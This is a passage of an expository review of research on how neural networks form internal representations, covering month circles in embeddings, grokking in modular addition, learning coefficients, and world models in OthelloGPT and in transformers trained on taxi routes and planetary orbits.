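When λ is zero, this is the earlier equation. When λ is 10, all the splits in the example are half learned at about 0.07τ. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) solved the general case in *From Lazy to Rich*. They call a network "lazy" if its internal representations hardly change during training and "rich" if they change substantially. Small starting weights alone don't guarantee rich learning, because the balance between layers also matters. Strongest-first learning is therefore a hypothesis to test in large language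 models.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis tested this view on a two-layer transformer. By epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), its predictions separated animals from plants. Finer categories, such as things that live in water, emerged between epochs 40 and 200. Their proof covers only squared error, but in a simulation with free vectors and cross-entropy loss, the modes also grew in order from strongest to weakest.

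Broad categories might be learned first for some other reason, such as being easier to compute. In another simulation, Zhao and Thrampoulidis used data in which some classes had many more examples than others, then reweighted the examples so that every mode had the same strength. The model then learned all the modes at the same time. Changing the strengths changed the order, as the theory requires, but this was shown only in the simple model with free vectors and squared error.

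Evidence from real language models is less direct. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the unembedding of Pythia models through training. Between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through, the unembedding reorganised, and linear probes began to recover broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, from its output vectors. This fits the view that models start learning strong patterns early, but the study did not calculate the modes of the training text, so it doesn't test the order in which models learn them.

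A network may learn something before its predictions show it. After "The keys to the cabinet", an early version of Pythia-1B preferred "is". When He and colleagues passed the same hidden vector through the unembedding from the end of training, "are" scored higher. The hidden vector already contained whether the subject was singular or plural, but the early unembedding did not yet turn that information into the right prediction. The late appearance of fine categories in the two-layer transformer's predictions could have a similar cause.

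### Why the months form a circle

Karkada and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a family of words with a known order. Each entry in their table is for a pair of words. It is the difference between how often the two appear near each other and how often they would by chance, divided by the average of those two frequencies. This is very close to the pointwise mutual information. Each of the table's modes gives one coordinate of a word's vector, equal to the word's weight in that mode times the square root of the mode's strength.

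Karkada and colleagues' central assumption is that how strongly two months co-occur depends only on the interval between them. January and February, for example, co-occur as strongly as November and December. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the strength of their co-occurrence unchanged.

For example, suppose the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0) for winter, (0, 1) for spring, (−1, 0) for summer and (0, −1) for autumn have exactly these dot products, and they are evenly spaced around a circle.

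For the twelve months, let *C*(*d*) be the entry for two months *d* apart, and give month *n* the weight cos(2π*n*/12). Multiplying the table by these weights gives, for month *m*,

Σ_d *C*(*d*) cos(2π(*m* − *d*)/12) = cos(2π*m*/12) × Σ_d *C*(*d*) cos(2π*d*/12)

The two sides are equal because the months *d* before and *d* after month *m* have the same entry, so their sine terms cancel. Applying the table to the cosine therefore gives the same cosine multiplied by a number, so the cosine is a mode and that number is its strength. The sine is also a mode, with the same strength, and together they give each month the coordinates of a point on a circle.

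Waves that repeat two or more times a year are also modes, but they are weaker because co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the interval. The wave that repeats twice a year bends the circle into a saddle, a shape earlier researchers had noticed in language models. Years of history don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. The measured curve has kinks at the two world wars, where Wikipedia's many articles about particular years break the symmetry.

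The predicted circle matched word vectors trained on 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B after the words "The month of the year is" followed by a month. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the fit for word vectors using a smaller sample of Wikipedia. The interval between months alone accounted for 87 percent of the variation between pairs. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months.

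The circle does not depend only on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues simulated removing all such sentences by replacing every entry in the table for a pair of months with the value expected by chance. With 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them came close to the erased values.

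The rest of the vocabulary makes this possible. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The limited number of dimensions also matters, because vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table would reproduce the erased entries too, while shorter vectors keep only the strong modes. The seasonal mode gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, so erasing 144 entries among millions barely affects it.

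Karkada and colleagues explain these results by treating the time of year, *t*, as a latent variable. Each seasonal word becomes more common near its own time of year, so averaging over *t* makes the co-occurrence of two words depend only on the interval between their times. This translation symmetry therefore follows from the latent variable. Their account resembles that of Shai and colleagues, in which a hidden state also shapes the text. But a belief state changes with every token of a passage, whereas word2vec gives "December" the same vector wherever it appears.

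The experiment shows that co-occurrence produces the circle in word vectors. For Gemma, the only evidence is a matching shape, because Karkada and colleagues did not retrain it on altered text.

### Chords, stars and other symmetries

Storan and colleagues extend the theory from shifts along a line or around a circle to any symmetry group, which is a set of moves that can be combined and undone. If the co-occurrence table stays the same under every move, the group determines the possible shapes of the modes, and the text determines only their strengths.

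They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. The moves were transposition, which shifts every note by the same interval, and inversion, which mirrors the notes and turns major chords into minor ones. A table that stays the same under both moves has 19 free numbers instead of 300, yet it accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the real table. The two strongest modes placed the chords on the circle of fifths, where neighbouring chords are a fifth apart, and the predicted positions had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the actual ones. A small transformer trained on chord sequences had a similar circle in its residual stream, with a similarity of 0.91.

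Their most ambitious case is the night sky. Other researchers had found that large language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere in the residual stream. If the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them, the strongest modes should form a sphere, and weaker modes should form finer patterns on it, like the faster waves around the calendar. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in the predicted order in five of the seven models they examined.

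The evidence for a link to text is weaker here. In 17 million tokens of Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of celestial objects had almost no relation to their positions. The two were correlated in four stargazing guides, but Storan and colleagues had chosen these from 24 astronomy books for that correlation. The guides' statistics produced a rough sphere, with a similarity of 0.55 to the true positions, compared with 0.92 for Mistral Large 2. Simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would match the model's similarity. A large model has plausibly read that much, but it may also have learned the positions another way, such as from lists of coordinates.

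Months, chords and stars are also favourable cases. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words will have no such symmetry.

### From good predictions to similar vectors

All these derivations use simplified models. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves a result that holds for any network with a softmax output, however it computes its context vectors, provided those vectors vary enough in every direction that separates tokens. The theorem compares two measures of how different two tokens are. One is the distance *r* between their output vectors. The other, *D*, compares the contexts in which they occur, and runs from 0 for identical contexts to 1 for no overlap. Up to an error, *D* lies between

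√(1 − exp(−*b*²*r*²/8)) and √(1 − exp(−*B*²*r*²/8))

where *b* and *B* depend on how much the context vectors vary. Both expressions grow with *r*, so tokens that occur in similar contexts must have nearby vectors, and tokens that occur in different contexts must have distant ones. The error is at most √(ε/*p*), where ε is the average gap between the network's loss and the lowest possible loss, and *p* is the frequency of the rarer token.

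The theorem doesn't involve gradient descent, so it supports the view that the text fixes this part of the geometry regardless of how training reaches it. But the guarantee is weak for most words. *D* is never more than 1, so the bounds are useless once the error reaches 1, which happens whenever ε is as large as *p*. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the average frequency is 0.00001, and no large language model is known to come that close to the lowest possible loss. In Wang's simulation, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79 across pairs of word groups, which suggests that the relation can hold in practice, but the simulated language was small and artificial.

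### What the tables leave out

Co-occurrence counts ignore word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" add the same word pairs to Karkada and colleagues' table, apart from small differences in distance weighting. The data-sparsity matrix keeps order, because the two sentences are different contexts with separate columns. But it treats every context as an unrelated label, so it can't be used to explain how a network combines "not" with "good", or what the network should do with a context that has no column. Most long contexts in real text never repeat, so a language model usually has to predict from contexts that have no column.

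Some patterns don't appear in pairwise counts. In Shai and colleagues' random-bits source, the third bit depends on the first two together, but any two of the three are independent. Every entry in a table of pair counts therefore has the value expected by chance, so word2vec would learn nothing from it, although the transformer learned the rule.

Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn pairwise statistics before more complex ones, and suggest that models build their context-dependent computations on top of the pairwise statistics. The word "May" is an example. In word vectors, it lies away from the circle formed by the other months, because its other meaning, as in "it may rain", gives it different neighbours. It is also out of place in Gemma when it appears alone. When the prompt makes clear that it is a month, "May" moves towards its place on the circle from one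 layer to the next. Pairwise statistics explain the circle, but Karkada and colleagues have no theory yet of how the layers move "May" onto it.

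## The view that training favours compact and separable solutions

The training text alone doesn't determine how a network will handle new contexts. A network that stored every training passage in a lookup table could reach the same training loss as one that had learned grammar.

The third explanation is that the way a network is built and trained favours compact solutions that handle different things separately. Gradient descent reaches some solutions much sooner than others, and the architecture makes some computations easy and others difficult. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step and so penalises solutions that need large weights.

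### Five hidden sources in one vocabulary

Suppose a text has two sources, each with hidden states A and B, and a predictor gives state A a probability of 0.7 for the first source and 0.6 for the second. A joint code lists the probabilities of all four combinations: 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. It needs three dimensions, because the four numbers must sum to one. A factored code stores only 0.7 and 0.6, so it needs two. With *N* sources of three states each, the joint code needs 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions and the factored code needs 2*N*.

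The factored code loses nothing if the sources are conditionally independent. This means that, given the tokens so far, learning the state of one source would not change the probabilities for the others. The sources may still influence each other through what they emit.

*Transformers learn factored representations* describes a test of whether a network learns a joint or a factored code. The researchers ran three copies of Mess3, the three-state source from the belief-state experiments, alongside two sources with four possible outputs each. The belief states of all five sources vary in two dimensions. Each combination of the five outputs was represented by a single token, giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens, or 433 with a start-of-sequence marker. Nothing in the data marked two tokens as sharing the output of, say, the second source. A joint code for the five beliefs needs 242 dimensions,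 compared with 10 for a factored code.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's final activations. By the same measure, a factored code would have needed 10 dimensions and a joint code 135. The network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint code, which left little alternative to the factored one. But a larger network with 480 dimensions, far more than the joint code needed, also learned the factored code.

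The researchers then varied the output of one source while holding the other four fixed, and recorded which directions in the activations changed. Before training, the directions for different sources overlapped heavily. Afterwards, the five sets of directions had a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they were close to orthogonal. The separation began in the embedding, which had learned to group tokens by the outputs they shared. A network trained on a chain of sources, each depending on the ones before it, also learned a factored code.

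The output layer probably explains part of this. The probabilities of independent sources multiply, so the ideal score for a token is a sum, log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*₅, with one term per source. The unembedding adds up contributions from different directions, so independent sources are an easy case for the factored code, which keeps them apart.

In a harder case, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, without marking which. In the earlier example of two-state sources, both beliefs in A start at 0.5, and the next token would raise both to 0.8 if it were genuine. If there is an even chance that the token is noise, the ideal probability that both sources are in state A is half of 0.64 plus half of 0.25, or 0.445. The separate beliefs are now 0.65 each, and multiplying them gives only 0.4225. The beliefs are now correlated because either both sources produced the evidence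 or neither did, and a factored code can't represent that correlation.

At every noise level, up to half of all tokens, the networks' internal code first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though this made their predictions less accurate than they could have been. The code later expanded into more dimensions and the networks recovered the lost accuracy, but with 5 percent noise or less it barely expanded.

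This is the best evidence for a bias towards separate parts, but it has another possible explanation. In the two-source example, the correlation is a small correction to beliefs that are already roughly right. A network that learns the strongest patterns first, like those of Saxe and colleagues, would also learn the separate beliefs before the correlation between them. The experiment shows the order of learning, but not whether compactness is the cause.

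The researchers trained these networks without weight decay, so it can't be the cause of the bias. Recurrent networks show the bias too. A simple one with 32 hidden dimensions also needed about 10 of them to capture 95 percent of the variation. One with 64 needed about 16, and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a more elaborate memory, also spread the variation over more dimensions, even with only 32 available. But a recurrent network with 256 dimensions, enough for the joint code, still ended up much closer to the factored code.

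### Modular addition, from input to output

The most complete account of any trained transformer describes one trained on modular addition rather than text. Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. The network reads two numbers and an equals sign and predicts the answer. Each question has one correct answer and there are only 12,769 questions, so the task is much more limited than predicting English, where a passage can continue in many ways and there are always new passages.

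In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of these questions, with weight decay, for 40,000 passes through the data. The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the rest. Around pass 10,000, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

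Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. The embedding places each number *n* on a circle, at an angle of *nk*/113 of a full turn. The network does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which they call key frequencies. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles.

Take 60 + 70 at frequency 14. The number 60 goes to 14 × 60/113 = 7.434 turns, which is the same position as 0.434 turns, or 156°. The number 70 goes to 0.673 turns, or 242°. The embedding stores the cosine and sine of each angle: (−0.914, 0.405) for 60 and (−0.468, −0.884) for 70. The attention and MLP layers combine them using the identity

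cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

which gives (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) ≈ 0.786. A similar identity gives the sine, 0.619. These are the coordinates of 38°, which is also where 17 lies on this circle.

The output layer scores each candidate answer *c* by the cosine of the angle between *c* and the sum. The correct answer, 17, scores 1, but 25 scores 0.998 at this frequency because eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn. The other frequencies separate the two answers. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

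Several tests confirmed that the network uses this method. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing their activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3 percent and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one key frequency from the scores badly hurt performance, while keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent. If the network uses this method, its output should depend on ten directions in the MLP, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues deleted those ten, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

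Knowing the method also let them track how it developed. At each point in training, they measured how well the network did using only the five key frequencies. This began to improve after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before test accuracy rose. Test accuracy jumped between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost the memorised answers that had been hiding the slowly growing circuit.

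Modular addition also provides direct evidence that the data alone don't determine which solution a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier studies in which the number of frequencies used by one-layer MLPs was about half the modulus, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. Changing the training settings could also produce a different circuit for the same task.

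### Weight decay and the cheaper circuit

If a network already answers every training question correctly, the training loss might seem to give it no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, point out that weight decay supplies one. In effect, it adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

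where α is the strength of the weight decay. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores for the correct answers with small weights. Suppose that a memorising circuit needs a sum of squared weights of 3 for each unit of score, and a general circuit needs 1. Shifting one unit of score from the first to the second leaves every training prediction the same and lowers the total loss by α. Gradient descent can therefore keep strengthening the general circuit at the expense of the memorising one. Memorisation comes first only because the network learns it faster.

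Whether memorising or learning a general rule takes smaller weights depends on the amount of training data. A network that memorises has to store more detail for each new example, whereas a general rule already covers it. Varma and colleagues confirmed that as the training set grows, memorising networks need larger weights to produce the same output scores, and generalising networks don't. Below some critical training set size, memorising should need smaller weights.

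This led them to predict that a network could also lose a general solution. They took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the same questions. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the remaining questions fell to almost zero. As they had predicted, this critical size was the same for every strength of weight decay, since changing the strength scales the penalty on both circuits equally. They also expected that some networks trained near the critical size might settle on a mixture of the two circuits, and at least 6 of 200 runs ended with middling accuracy.

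These results are strong evidence because they were predicted in advance. They also limit the view's scope, since training favoured the general rule only when the data made memorising inefficient.

Varma and colleagues acknowledged that their account does not explain why grokking can happen without weight decay, though it is slower and harder to produce. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced part of the difficulty to rounding. Once a network answers every training question correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy by scaling up all its scores, which changes none of its answers. Eventually the correct answer's term in the softmax is so much larger than the others that the computer rounds the others away. The error on the correct answer becomes exactly zero, and learning stalls. With a replacement for the softmax that avoids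 this rounding, networks generalised without weight decay while their weights grew substantially, so grokking does not require weights to shrink. Prieto and colleagues also removed the part of each update that only scales up the scores, and the delay before generalisation disappeared.

Other recent work explains how long the delay lasts. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) describes changes to the weights that leave all training predictions the same but affect predictions on new inputs. The training loss has no gradient in these directions, so only weight decay moves the weights along them. In its simplest form, weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηα at every step, where η is the learning rate and α is the weight-decay coefficient. With η = 0.001 and α = 1, an unneeded weight falls to 37 percent of its size in about 1,000 steps. With α = 0.1, it takes about 10,000. *A Spectral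 Theory of Grokking* (2026) also reports that the delay is inversely related to ηα, across a grid of 84 by 90 trained networks.

More weight decay helps networks generalise only up to a point. In the experiments in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), no networks generalised when the weight decay α was 0.01 or below. All of them did when α was between 0.1 and 1, and the time they took fell about sixfold as α increased over that range. Only three of ten generalised when α was 2, and none did when it was 5.

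Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, derive the upper limit in a model simple enough to solve. Its inputs contain one useful feature of small size ε, which always gives the right answer, and many random features that help only with memorising. When there are more examples than random features, the useful feature ends up with strength

1 − α/(ε*q*)

or zero if this is negative. Here *q* is roughly the share of the training labels that the random features can't fit. With ε = 0.01 and *q* = 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 leaves a strength of 0.9, and a weight decay of 0.001 leaves nothing. The delay in this model doesn't need weight decay at all. The network uses the useful feature through a product of two weights, which grows slowly at first, like the singular modes in the networks of Saxe and colleagues.

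Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking occurs even in ridge regression, which fits a linear formula with a penalty on large weights and has no circuit to discover. They also proved that training settings can lengthen the delay before generalisation or remove it. So late generalisation alone doesn't show that a network has found an abstraction. In modular addition, the evidence for the abstraction is the circuit that researchers have worked out. Efficiency still explains which circuit the network ends up using under weight decay, but it is one of several causes of the delay.

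### A measure of compactness

"Compact" has so far meant few dimensions in one experiment and small weights in another. If researchers can choose the measure after seeing the result, they can call almost any solution compact. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, provides a measure they can fix beforehand. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) adapted that measure to individual trained networks.

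The idea is to ask how precisely the weights must be set. Start from a solution and collect all nearby settings of the weights whose loss is higher by at most ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose a network has two weights and its excess loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂². The region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss ignores the second weight and the excess is just *w*₁², the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the disc 100-fold and the strip only tenfold. A low λ means that many settings work almost equally well, so it takes less information to specify one of them.

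The theory also weighs this complexity against accuracy. In Bayesian learning from *n* examples, the solution with the lowest value of

*n* × loss + λ log *n*

receives the most probability, leaving out smaller terms. Between two solutions with equal loss, the simpler one wins. But suppose that one has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 30. The simpler solution wins up to about 20,000 examples, after which the more accurate one takes over. On this account, a compact solution can be the favourite early on and lose its place later, much as the noisy-token networks began with a factored code and then expanded.

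Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, applied the measure to modular addition. They derived formulas for λ in small networks whose neurons square their input, and found that λ was higher for memorising solutions than for general ones. Estimates of λ made during training, from the training data alone, tracked the onset of generalisation. Cullen and colleagues note that the theory addresses which solution is preferred, but not when gradient descent reaches it.

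In language models, by contrast, λ usually rises during training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights. Plateaus in the estimate divided training into five stages. Four of them matched identifiable changes, as the model learned common word pairs, then longer phrases, and then developed the two parts of a circuit that continues repeated sequences. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that the fifth remained unexplained. According to *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), λ typically, though not always, increases during such stages. So the claim that training favours compact solutions can at most mean that networks become more complex only when doing so lowers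 the loss enough, not that they become simpler as they learn.

Researchers can also test the measure in larger models by rounding the weights, which should do little harm if a solution tolerates imprecise weights. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and recorded how many distinct values each model needed to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over a large range of training checkpoints, this number rose almost linearly with the estimate of λ (*R*² = 0.98), but both quantities rise during training, which makes a close fit easier to get. The estimates of λ also depend on the method's settings and probably differ from the true values. In small models, where more is known, Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase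 transitions*, recovered some of the expected scaling laws but found deviations from others.

Two obstacles prevent a proper test of this view in language models. The theory describes Bayesian learning as the number of examples grows, and Hoogland and colleagues say that its general connection to training by gradient descent is not yet understood. A test would also require calculating λ for several candidate solutions before training, then seeing which one the network reached. Cullen and colleagues could do this because they had formulas for small networks, but no such formulas exist for large transformers. Even with such formulas, λ would measure only compactness. It is a single number for a whole solution, so it can't be used to tell whether the network keeps separate things in separate directions.

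## The view that training produces many local rules

Gradient descent lowers the loss on one batch of examples at a time, and it can do so by learning a rule that helps in only one kind of situation. A network could therefore end up with thousands of partial rules that usually agree, instead of a single consistent model of what generates the text. Its predictions would differ from those of a network with such a model only where the rules conflict or none applies.

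*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of how little accurate prediction can prove. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the grid, yet its next move is legal in more than 99 percent of the possible states. Better tests have to cover more than the next move, or else examine the network's internal workings.

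### OthelloGPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs that may have changed several times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The training data contained no boards, colours or rules. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before. Memorised games could not explain this, because a model trained without any game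 that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent on ordinary games.

They then tried to read the board from the activations. A linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty was wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7 percent. To test whether the network used this board, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. If the network computes its moves from a single board, its predictions should change to the moves that are legal on the edited board. The predictions did change in this way, even for boards that no legal game can reach.

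Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the code was linear after all. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, whichever colour that player has. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then

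colour = *m* × *t*

where +1 means black. A linear probe can add *m* and *t* but can't multiply them, so it fails on colour even when both are easy to read. With the labels changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached an accuracy of 99.6 percent, compared with 75 percent for colours.

The new encoding also made editing simpler. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream changed the owner of a disc. Judged against the edited board, the model's predictions averaged 2.7 errors before the edit and 0.10 after it, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed.

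The same study found that the network could also find legal moves without first working out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the whole board could first be read correctly with the layer at which the unembedding first gave the correct legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board, which could not happen if the network always worked out the board first. Late in the game most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be legal, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed late-game predictions correctly, which suggests that the network uses both methods.

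Later work broke the computation into smaller rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that Lin and colleagues identified in 2024. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's discs. This is often right, but if C4 already belonged to the player, the trapped line ends there and D4 should not change. In that case, the final board is correct only if other neurons counteract this neuron's effect on D4.

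Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from at most four successive yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. The trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The researchers then switched off the neurons associated with one line of discs that makes a particular square legal. For the 48 squares outside the central area, the square's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of positions where that line made it legal, compared with 8 percent where a different line did. The neurons matter for their own line, but in most positions something else kept the probability from falling that far.

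The local rules found in these results can coexist with a single board in the same network. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't loop over the directions on a board, so even a general rule for legal moves might need separate neurons for separate lines. In OthelloGPT, rules in the early layers mostly build the board, and rules in layers 5 and 6 use it to find legal moves. The two descriptions differ only in whether the rules combine into a correct board in unusual positions.

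### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues based their tests on a theorem about systems with a finite number of states. Under this theorem, two states are different only if some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. A model shows compression, the property measured in the earlier taxi experiment, if it accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same state. It shows distinction if, after routes to different states, the continuations it accepts differ exactly where the legal continuations differ.

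Researchers trained transformers on routes between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as "east" and "north". The networks were never given the map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

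| Test (1 is perfect) | Shortest routes | Shortest after random changes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction: accepted differences that are real | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction: real differences that are accepted | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
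| Valid routes without detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes with 1% of turns replaced at random | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced at random | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 0.01, and a pair of routes fails if the network accepts any continuation after one route but not the other. A pair can fail because the same turn has a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after the other. The score of 0.50 for random walks may therefore understate that network's consistency.

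The detour test doesn't depend on such a threshold. The researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. A driver with a correct map would plan a new route from wherever the detour led. The network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99 percent of the time without detours, but 69 percent of the time when each turn had a 1 percent chance of being replaced.

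They also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The map contained streets running in physically impossible directions and passing over other streets. Occasional errors by a network with a correct map could not explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, they got a map much closer to the real one.

Much of the difference between the networks comes from their training data. Shortest routes rarely show how to recover from a wrong turn, whereas random walks reach the same places by many different routes. Experiments with Othello gave a similar result. The OthelloGPT trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, and played almost perfectly after detours. A version trained on about 110,000 championship games did badly on both and failed as soon as the researchers introduced detours. Next-token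 prediction can therefore produce a fairly coherent model when the training data cover enough situations. Most human writing is more like the championship games than the random ones, because people write with a purpose.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21. The eight models tested scored between 0.08 and 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence about current models.

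### Planetary orbits and merged states

A network can also contain information that it doesn't use when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with planetary orbits. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence gave the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 tokens. In new solar systems, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

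Newton's laws predict these orbits from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. If the network had organised its knowledge around these quantities, it should have been able to learn a simple function of them from a few examples and apply it correctly to others. The researchers trained it further on 100 small datasets of such examples. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

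They also trained it to predict gravitational force, which is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² for two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ a distance *r* apart. Given 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to find a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's formula every time.

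The strange formulas are weaker evidence than they seem. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass cancels out of the planet's acceleration, so the orbit contains almost no information about it. Even a network that had learned gravity perfectly would have to guess the mass of an unfamiliar planet. This explains the poor predictions within our solar system less well, because each planet's mass is constant there and the network could learn it from a few examples.

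In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the coordinates were converted into tokens. Each of the 7,000 tokens starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn which tokens stand for neighbouring positions. In the original network, a linear probe for the coordinates had an *R*² of only 0.86, and nearby points on an orbit were scrambled.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves. When a network could use 100 past positions, probes could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two positions, the force became almost perfectly readable (0.999) and the ellipse less so (about 0.9). Over a short time step Δ*t*,

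next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

so a network with only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. A network with a long history can fit an ellipse and continue it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. This also gave better predictions.

A network that has not learned Newton's law may therefore still have a coherent model of another kind. But these networks were trained to predict numbers by minimising squared error rather than to predict the next token, and every planet orbited a sun of the same mass. The evidence also comes only from probes, not interventions.

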